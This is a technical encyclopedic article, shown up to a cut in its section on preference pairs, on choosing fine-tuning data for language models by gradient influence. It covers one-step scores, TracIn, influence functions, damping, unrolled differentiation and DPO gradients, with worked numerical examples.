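# Choosing training data by gradient influence: methods, approximations, and whether gradients predict what an update does

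## Background: training data, gradients and three meanings of "the effect of an update"

Data selection by gradient influence is a family of methods for choosing which examples to train a machine-learning model on. Each method scores every candidate example by estimating how training on it would change the model's performance on a target task. The score usually comes from comparing two gradients (vectors that describe how the model's error changes with its parameters), one for the candidate and one for a small set of examples that represent the task. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Researchers now use it to choose data for fine-tuning large language models, which means training a general model further for particular work.

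### The selection problem

People who fine-tune a language model often have a great deal of general training data and only a handful of examples of the task they care about. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, set the problem out formally. There is a candidate pool $\mathcal{D}$, a query set of $M$ examples $q_1, \dots, q_M$ from the target task, and a training budget of $B$ examples. The aim is to find the subset $S$ of size $B$ that gives the lowest average loss on the query set when the model trains on $S$ alone:

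$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |S| = B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j)$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the model's parameters after training on $S$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of error. The query set is a proxy for the full task, which is the actual target but isn't available when selecting data.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, worked with proportions that are typical of the problem. Their pool held about 270,000 examples and their budget was 5 per cent of it. The query set had 285 examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and just nine for TyDiQA, a question-answering test in nine languages. The number of different subsets of that size has more than 23,000 digits, and finding the true value of any one of them takes a training run. Practical methods therefore score the candidates and pick from the top of the ranking. (Training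 on the query set itself looks like an obvious shortcut. Xia and colleagues tried it and got much worse results.)

### Losses, gradients and training steps

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the correct response, averaged over those tokens. It is near zero when the model gives the correct tokens probabilities close to one. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each model parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

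Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a short way against the gradient. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, one step on an example $z$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_t)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. Real training averages the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step, and language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales every entry of the gradient in the light of earlier ones. A full pass through the data is an epoch, and a saved copy of the parameters is a checkpoint.

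The rest of this section relies mostly on two vector operations, the dot product and the cosine. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. Take a toy model with two parameters, a candidate whose gradient is (3, 4) and a query whose gradient is (4, 3). The dot product is 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine is 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the candidate should lower the query loss by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. If the query gradient were (−4, −3), the same step would raise the query loss by about 0.24. If it were (−4, 3), the dot product would be zero and the step should make almost no difference. In general, a positive dot product predicts a fall in the loss on the other example and a negative one predicts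 a rise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the rule in the same form.

Xia and colleagues observed that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, because the gradient of a response is an average over its tokens. Ranking by dot product therefore favoured short examples and hurt the results, so they switched to the cosine. However, the cosine ignores how large a step each example would cause.

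### Instructions, preferences and the two rival ideas

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts that each come with one good response. Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, and an annotator has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*). One way to use these pairs is to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning until its responses get high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

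Gradient methods keep the pairs whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the query set. The main alternative that needs less compute is to rank pairs by their reward gap, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does. Computing a reward gap takes only forward passes, in which the model processes text and outputs probabilities, while computing a gradient also takes a backward pass through the whole network. But the reward gap is computed without a query set, so it can pick out pairs that serve a particular goal only if the size of the gap is related to how useful a pair is for that goal.

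### Three things "the effect of an example" can mean

Disputes about whether influence scores work are often about which effect the scores should predict. Rege (2026) makes this point in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* about research on models that gather their own data, and it also applies to fixed datasets. The example of someone learning French from flashcards is enough to distinguish the main possible effects.

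Suppose she studies the card for *vélo* and takes a short quiz a minute later. The change in her quiz result is the effect of one step. For a model, this effect is the query loss just before a single training step on the candidate minus the query loss just after. The one-step score, which is the dot product of the two gradients, estimates this difference when multiplied by the learning rate. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presented TracIn, a method that adds up these estimates over every step at which a run used the example. In its idealized form, with one example per step and exact loss changes, the totals for all the examples sum to the whole fall in loss between the start and end of training. These totals describe only the run that took place, and a run without the example would not necessarily have ended with a loss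 higher by that example's total.

Now suppose she studies a deck of 500 cards, including *vélo*, for a month and then takes an exam. Her result is the effect of a whole run, and it reflects the deck as a whole. For a model, the corresponding quantity is its query loss, or its score on the task's own test, after training on a chosen subset. This is what someone selecting data most wants to know. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) frames attribution as predicting what a measurement would have been had the same model been trained on a different dataset. *GRASP* (2026) adds a distinction that most selection methods ignore: a method can assign each example a fixed number, or it can predict the outcome for a whole subset and let each example's contribution depend on the other examples in it. Comparisons of subsets also have to hold the training recipe and computing budget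 constant, or a better result may only reflect more training.

The leave-one-out effect is the difference between two such months. She (or, more realistically, her twin) repeats the month with the other 499 cards, and the two exam results are set side by side. In symbols, for a training set $D$, an example $z$ and a query $q$, it is

$$\ell(q; \theta_{D \setminus z}) - \ell(q; \theta_D)$$

which is positive when the example helped. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call it the simplest measure of influence and the oldest. Measuring it for all $n$ examples takes $n + 1$ training runs.

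#### Why a score can predict one and miss another

The three meanings differ most clearly when the data contains copies. If the box holds two cards for *vélo*, removing either one doesn't lower the exam score, although each helped when the learner studied it. Garima and colleagues used this case to argue that leaving one example out is the wrong comparison for data with duplicates. One-step scores have the opposite problem. Xia and colleagues list among the limitations of LESS that two identical examples both receive the full score, as if the second would help as much as the first. Adding up one-step scores therefore overstates what a group of near copies contributes, while adding up leave-one-out effects understates it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report more generally that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate leave-one-out effects.

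A gradient also describes the loss only near the current parameters, and after a few hundred steps the parameters have moved away. Xia and colleagues point out that data selection adds a circularity, because the later checkpoints at which one would like to compute gradients depend on data not yet selected. They therefore train briefly on a random sample and take the gradients from that run.

Influence functions use curvature as well as gradients to estimate the leave-one-out effect, but their estimates are not always accurate. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the estimates agreed closely with actual retraining for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but poorly for neural networks. They traced most of the mismatch to the two procedures measuring different things. Retraining starts again from random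 parameters and may end with quite different ones, whereas the influence function estimates a small adjustment to the existing model.

Chance is a further obstacle, and perhaps the worst one for single examples. Training involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so the same data can yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. One example among many thousands shifts the result very little, and that shift can disappear in the variation between runs. Averaging helps slowly, since halving the error takes about four times as many runs. To measure the leave-one-out effect of just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 runs. Each of 50 random seeds required one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example. The problem is milder for larger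 subsets, but *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) still describes it as common practice to average five or more runs per subset. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data deleted because it looked unimportant in one run may turn out to matter in the next. Even an average can miss an effect, as with the images of handwritten digits that Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified, whose removal changed the spread of outcomes across runs a good deal but the mean very little.

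*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) avoids the noise by using a version of leave-one-out that drops the example from a single step of a particular run and leaves the rest of the training procedure, including the batches, unchanged. This isolates the example's effect, but only for that run.

When a model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, changing one update also changes the data the model produces afterwards. Rege separates the effect of the change when the data from the original run is held fixed from the effect when the altered model collects new data. In one example, a simple game of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, the two effects have opposite signs. A score could therefore be exactly right about one effect and have the wrong sign for the other.

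All of this concerns loss, but people mostly want something else, such as correct answers, and a method that predicts the query loss very well may still do worse on that measure. Nayak and colleagues trained models on subsets at different distances from the query set and found cases where data chosen by a sentence encoder gave a much higher query loss than data chosen by gradients, but a better score on the task's own test.

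### A short history

The field takes its central term from Hampel (1974), *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, which studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data. This derivative measures how sensitive the estimator is to small disturbances, which matters because a single outlier can move an ordinary least-squares line arbitrarily far. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea into deep learning. It approximated how a prediction would change without a given training example, and did so without retraining the model or explicitly forming the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the formula. TracIn (2020) dropped the Hessian and instead summed gradient comparisons across saved checkpoints, mainly to explain predictions and find mislabelled examples. LESS (2024)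 used the same kind of sum to choose instruction data, with changes to suit Adam, responses of varying length and the size of language models.

### Kinds of evidence

Three kinds of evidence bear on these methods, and none can replace the others. A mathematical derivation shows which quantity a score approximates and under what assumptions, but whether a large network meets those assumptions has to be tested. Other studies compare an approximate score with one that takes more computation, but close agreement means little if the second score predicts poorly. Direct tests compare scores with the changes measured after taking the step or repeating the training run. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether gradients predict what an update does, but they take so much computation that they are usually limited to small models or few examples.

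Other researchers set up the data so that they know the right answer in advance. Garima and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the examples in their image datasets a wrong label and counted how many of these reached the top of the ranking. This tests whether a score can find bad examples, but not how much a model gains from good ones. In contests, researchers train models on the data that rival methods select and compare the results. Contests are the closest to practice, but their outcome also depends on the rule that turns scores into a subset, on the budget and on luck. According to Nayak and colleagues, published comparisons differ widely in budget and often omit the model's score before any fine-tuning, which readers need in order to tell whether the selected data helped at all.

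## The mathematics of the one-step score and the influence function

The influence function compares the same two gradients as the one-step score but also accounts for the curvature of the training loss, and the two measures can rank the same candidates in opposite orders.

### From one training step to a dot product

Write $g_p$ for the gradient of the loss on a candidate $p$ and $g_q$ for the gradient of the loss on a query $q$, both at the current parameters $\theta$. A step of stochastic gradient descent on $p$ moves the parameters to $\theta' = \theta - \eta g_p$. A Taylor expansion approximates the query loss at the new point from its derivatives at the old one:

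$$\ell(q;\theta') = \ell(q;\theta) + g_q^\top(\theta'-\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta'-\theta)^\top H_q\,(\theta'-\theta) + \dots$$

Here $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss. Substituting the step and rearranging gives the fall in query loss:

$$\ell(q;\theta) - \ell(q;\theta') = \eta\, g_q^\top g_p \;-\; \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_p^\top H_q\, g_p \;+\; O(\eta^3)$$

The one-step score keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) still derives the score this way for choosing fine-tuning data. The main error is the omitted second-order term, which grows with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate halves the predicted drop in query loss but cuts the error to about a quarter. The score overstates the benefit where the query loss curves upwards along the candidate's gradient.

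The score is linear in each gradient, so the average score against a query set equals the score against the set's average gradient. One query vector is therefore enough. Likewise, the predicted effect of a batch is the average of the predictions for its members.

### Two candidates worked by hand

Take a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a query loss of $(a^2 + 4b^2)/2$. At $a = b = 1$ the loss is 2.5 and its gradient is (1, 4). Candidate A has gradient (2, 0) and candidate B has gradient (0, 1).

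| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the query gradient | 2 | 4 |
| Step size 0.1: predicted drop | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Step size 0.1: true drop | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Step size 1: predicted drop | 2 | 4 |
| Step size 1: true drop | 0 | 2 |

At the small step size, the predictions are slightly too high. At step size 1, the step on A moves $a$ from 1 to −1, past the minimum to a point with the same loss, although the predicted drop was 2. The step on B moves $b$ from 1 to its best value, 0, and the loss falls by half as much as predicted.

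B stays ahead of A at both step sizes because the error term happens to be the same for both candidates. Error terms can differ between candidates, and a large one can reverse the predicted sign. For example, a candidate with gradient (4, −0.9) has a dot product of 0.4 with the query gradient, so the predicted drop at step size 0.1 is 0.04, but the query loss rises by 0.056. The sign is most likely to be wrong for candidates with long gradients nearly at right angles to the query's, since their first-order term is small and their second-order term is large.

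### TracIn: adding up the steps

In symbols, TracIn's sum of one-step estimates over a training run is

$$\text{TracIn}(p,q) = \sum_{t:\ p \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top \nabla\ell(p;\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $b$ is the number of examples in it. With more than one example in a batch, the exact change in loss belongs to the batch as a whole, and Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide it among the members. The first-order estimate has a separate term for each member, so the problem disappears.

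Computing this sum exactly would mean replaying the entire run. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

$$\text{TracInCP}(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla\ell(p;\theta_{t_i})$$

This formula assumes that the run visits every example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It leaves out the order of the examples, which Garima and colleagues consider something of an improvement because another run would shuffle them differently. They also interpret the formula as an estimate of the effect that $p$ would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint. Under that interpretation, $p$ need not have been in the training data, which makes the formula usable for selection.

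The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from stretches where the loss is falling steadily. Gradients are tiny after convergence, so late checkpoints add little, and the final model alone can give noisy scores. The researchers also searched for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the model learns different classes at different times.

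### What the cosine changes

With a single query gradient, dividing by the query's length doesn't change the ranking, but dividing by the candidate's length can. In the example, the cosines are about 0.24 for A and 0.97 for B, so B's lead grows from a factor of two to a factor of four. A third candidate with gradient (3, 1) has a dot product of 7, which is higher than B's, and a step of size 0.1 on it lowers the query loss by 0.635, more than the same step on B does. But its cosine is only 0.54, so a cosine ranking still puts B first.

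The cosine therefore ranks candidates by the predicted drop per unit of distance moved. This is appropriate if differences in gradient length are an artefact, as Xia and colleagues concluded about long and short responses, but not if a long gradient means that the model has a lot to learn from the example. Normalization can also keep a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) normalize influence functions for this reason in *Under the Influence*.

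Unlike the sum of the dot products for a group of examples, the sum of their cosines does not estimate a change in loss, though it can still be used for ranking.

### Why Adam's step is not the gradient

The derivation assumed a step along $-g_p$. Adam takes a different step. It keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, entry by entry:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_p, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_p^2$$

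The step is then $-\eta\,\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is $m_{t+1}$ divided by the square root of $v_{t+1}$, with both averages corrected for starting at zero. The Taylor expansion holds for any small step, so Xia and colleagues replace $g_q^\top g_p$ with $g_q^\top \Gamma$. The query gradient $g_q$ stays the same because the optimizer never takes a step on the query.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Adam has no history on its first step, so every non-zero entry of $\Gamma$ is 1 or −1. A's gradient of (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), and its predicted drop per unit of learning rate falls from 2 to 1, while B's stays at 4. Now suppose that earlier gradients had typical sizes of 1 along $a$ and 10 along $b$. If we ignore the running average $m$, Adam divides A's gradient by 1 and B's by 10, so the scores become 2 for A and 0.4 for B.

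The right score thus depends on the optimizer's state, which depends on data the model has already seen. Xia and colleagues take $m$ and $v$ from their warm-up run. The simpler formula would be correct if they trained with plain gradient descent, but they found that training this way made the fine-tuned models significantly worse.

### Deriving the influence function

The influence function starts from a finished model instead of a single step. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples and $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimize it. Now give the candidate a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimize again:

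$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(p;\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(p;\theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

If the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation defines $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$ as a smooth function near $\varepsilon = 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

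$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + g_p = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_p$$

By the chain rule, the query loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\ell(q;\theta^*(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon} = -\,g_q^\top H^{-1} g_p$$

$g_q^\top H^{-1} g_p$ is the rate at which the query loss falls as the candidate gains weight. Removing an example from the training set amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is this score divided by $n$. Signs differ between papers because some differentiate for more weight and others for less. Koh and Liang describe the same calculation as fitting a quadratic to the training loss and moving to its minimum in one step.

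If $H$ is the identity matrix, the score is $g_q^\top g_p$, the same dot product as before. Sindlinger and colleagues treat plain gradient similarity as an influence function with no correction for curvature. Any positive multiple of the identity gives the same ranking, so the dot product is a good substitute when the training loss curves about equally in every direction.

In the two-candidate example, suppose that the training loss has its minimum at $a = b = 1$ and curvature of 1 along $a$ and 4 along $b$. Then $H^{-1}$ leaves the first entry of a gradient unchanged and divides the second by 4. A scores 1 × 2 = 2 and B scores 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1, so A now comes first. Computing the change in query loss exactly gives the same order. If the training loss is exactly quadratic and the candidates' gradients stay constant, an extra weight of 0.1 on A moves the minimum to $a = 0.8$ and lowers the query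 loss by 0.18. The same weight on B moves the minimum to $b = 0.975$ and lowers the query loss by 0.099.

B loses its lead because the rest of the training data holds $b$ in place four times as firmly as $a$. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. They showed its importance with a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Under the full formula, many images with the test image's label came out as harmful.

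### Where the assumptions fail

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate the conditions under which the influence function is well defined. The one-step score has its own, less demanding assumptions.

The derivation of the influence function set the gradient of the training loss to zero, which requires training to reach a minimum. In practice people stop earlier, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang trained a small image network for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Away from a minimum, the step to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation contains an extra term, $-H^{-1}\nabla J$, which describes the rest of the training and doesn't depend on the candidate. The influence function omits this term, but actual retraining can include it. The one-step score doesn't require a minimum,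 because a Taylor expansion is valid at any point.

The Hessian must also be positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks have many flat directions, in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss, and the Hessian then has no inverse. Nearly flat directions produce very large scores. If the curvature along $a$ were 0.01 instead of 1, A's score would be 200. Negative curvature is worse because it can reverse a score's sign. If the curvature along $b$ were −4, B's score would be −1, and B would count as harmful although its gradient points the same way as the query's. Klochkov and Liu (2024) note in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* that negative curvature occurs in real networks and isn't always small.

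Researchers use two repairs, often together. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This curvature is never negative for the usual losses. The second, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so the score becomes $g_q^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_p$. The choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking. In the example, A scores $2/(1+\lambda)$ and B scores $4/(4+\lambda)$, so A ranks higher when $\lambda$ is below 2 and B ranks higher when it is above 2. When $\lambda$ is very large, the curvature has little effect and the ranking matches that of the dot product.

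Both formulas assume small changes. The one-step score assumes a small learning rate, as the example showed, and the influence function assumes a small change in the weight on training examples. Removing one example out of many thousands is usually a small enough change, but removing a large group is not. When Bae and colleagues deleted more of the training set in their 2022 experiments, the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply. The error was smaller in wider networks, which behave more like linear models.

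Selection methods also add up scores, as if each example's effect were independent of the others. The second-order term shows when this holds. For two steps with gradients $g_p$ and $g_r$, the expansion contains a cross term, $-\eta^2 g_p^\top H_q\, g_r$, that neither score includes. For A and B it is zero, since they move different parameters and the curvature doesn't link them. At step size 0.1, their true drops are 0.18 and 0.38, and the two steps together give a drop of exactly 0.56. The effects of two copies of B don't add in this way. At step size 0.5, each copy has a predicted drop of 2. If the gradient of B's own loss stays at (0, 1), the first step lowers the query loss by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and a third would raise it by 0.5. A method that selects the highest scores is especially prone to this error, because candidates that all align with one query gradient also tend to resemble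 one another.

### What damped influence functions estimate

If neural networks break the assumptions and researchers repair the formula, it is fair to ask what the repaired formula estimates. Bae and colleagues answered by dividing the distance between the influence estimate and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining begins from the original starting values, not from the trained parameters.
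- Damping penalizes movement away from those parameters.
- The parameters are usually not at a minimum, so retraining also includes some of the effect of training for longer.
- The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Practical algorithms solve for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

They measured each part on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. For the neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the distance. The last two, which are the actual approximation errors, were at least ten times smaller in most cases. In the language model, which they trained for only ten epochs, stopping before convergence contributed the most.

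They then defined a quantity that already contains the first three differences, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters, $f(\theta, x_i)$ for the network's output on training input $x_i$ and $\varepsilon$ now for the weight removed from the example $p$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\ -\ \varepsilon\,\ell(p;\theta)\ +\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

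The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation at the old output. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing this term is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions in place of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on $p$, and the third is the damping. The PBRF therefore describes the model that results from unlearning $p$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the trained parameters minimize this objective exactly, however early training stopped, so the derivation using the implicit function theorem is valid.

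Influence estimates matched the PBRF far better than they matched retraining. For a small network on handwritten digits, their correlation with the measured change in test loss was −0.55 when the network was retrained from its initial parameters, 0.22 when training continued from the trained parameters, and 0.98 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. These experiments deleted only 20 examples, one at a time, and the estimates sometimes predicted the order of the examples less well. For one of the five networks, the rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.52.

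Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still useful because tasks such as finding influential or mislabelled examples don't require the exact result of retraining. They consider the influence function preferable in one respect, since the effect of extra training is only a nuisance to someone who wants to know about a single example. In the comments on *Influence functions*, an online explainer of the method, a reader objected that one really wants the result of retraining when interpreting a model. The post's author replied that the local estimate still gives useful information about what a model takes from its data, but conceded that it would miss an example that had set off an abrupt change earlier in training.

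The PBRF only partly matches the setting of data selection. Like fine-tuning, it starts from an existing model rather than from random values. But fine-tuning on a selected subset is supposed to change the model's predictions, often a great deal, while the PBRF measures the response when those predictions stay nearly fixed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the mismatch with retraining to noise between training runs, not to influence functions. They also derive the influence function without assuming a single minimum. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles quickly enough into a local minimum, the sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight converges to $H^{-1}g_p$, plus a part that lies in flat directions. The theorem requires that the example's gradient has no component in those flat directions, and if training ends at a saddle point, the sensitivity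 should grow without limit. In a small regression task, the two quantities reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The noise and damping accounts are partly compatible, since noise can explain a low correlation, but damping changes the target even without noise.

### Unrolling: following an effect through later steps

Unrolling keeps the training run in the calculation. Suppose that a run uses $p$ at step $k$, and increase its weight by a small $\varepsilon$. The parameters shift by $-\varepsilon\eta\, g_p$ (for a batch of one). The next step begins from a slightly different point and so has a slightly different gradient, and to first order this multiplies the shift by $I - \eta H_{k+1}$, where $H_{k+1}$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Every later step does the same with its own Hessian. By the end of the run the shift is

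$$-\varepsilon\eta\,(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{k+2})(I-\eta H_{k+1})\,g_p$$

and the effects of all the steps that used $p$ add up. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe the consequence as forgetting: later training erases an example's effect in directions of high curvature and preserves it in directions of low curvature.

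This can happen quickly with the two candidates. One step of size 0.1 on each gives a first-order drop of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. If training then continues on the original data, again with curvature 1 along $a$ and 4 along $b$, each further step multiplies A's effect by 0.9 and B's by 0.6. After two further steps, A's effect is larger, at 0.162 compared with 0.144 for B. After ten, A's effect is 0.07 and B's is about 0.002. TracIn would still assign both their original amounts, because it records each effect when it occurs and doesn't account for how later steps change it.

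Now suppose that the candidate has its extra weight at every one of $K$ steps. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) derives the sum for a model near a minimum, where the Hessian $H$ stays the same. The total shift is $-\varepsilon S_K g_p$, with

$$S_K = \eta\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^t = \big(I-(I-\eta H)^K\big)H^{-1}$$

With $K = 1$ this is $\eta I$, which gives the one-step score. If the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable, then as $K$ grows $S_K$ approaches $H^{-1}$, which gives the influence function. The scores $g_q^\top S_K\, g_p$ for the example, at a learning rate of 0.1, are:

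| Steps | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.00 |

B is the better choice for runs of up to six steps, and A for longer runs. Both formulas are correct, but for runs of different lengths. The choice depends on the curvature and on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, $\eta K$. Bae, Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a smooth approximation, in which a direction with curvature $\sigma$ gets the factor $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. With this factor, the ranking switches when $\eta K$ is about 0.61. The factor behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with damping $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, so a heavily damped influence function is roughly an estimate for a short run.

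Unrolling does not require training to have converged or the loss to have a unique minimum, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also stresses. It can account for the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and when an example appeared in training. It can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages, which an influence function computed on the combined data cannot do.

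The exact calculation is hard to scale because working backwards from the end of a run requires storing the parameters of every step. In 2024, the largest model for which Bae, Lin and colleagues could find an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead carry the shift forwards during training, so memory doesn't grow with the length of the run, but each example needs its own shift vector. SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. They used six checkpoints, which required about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. They also tried simplifying the method by setting the Hessians to zero, but this removes the forgetting and made the estimates worse.

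## Preference pairs: gradient differences and reward gaps on paper

The one-step score and the influence function apply to any differentiable loss. For preference pairs, the usual loss is the DPO loss. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, multiplied by a number that depends only on the reward gap between the responses. A selection method needs the gradient difference to tell whether an update would lower the query loss.

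### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It asks for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest reward $r$ while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before preference training. A constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the solution is

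$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the implicit reward gap is

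$$z = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, an annotator prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and the gap is the first response's true reward minus the second's. DPO replaces the true gap with the implicit gap $z$ and maximizes the likelihood of the annotators' choices, so the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$.

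The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of $z$ is $\beta(g_w - g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two responses. Writing $d = g_w - g_l$ for the gradient difference,

$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,d$$

A descent step moves the parameters along $d$, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-z)$ falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. If the model ranks the rejected response higher, with a gap of −2, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

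A gap of 2 represents a large change in the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is $e^{20}$ times, or nearly 500 million times, what it was under the reference model. (Such factors are possible because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens.)

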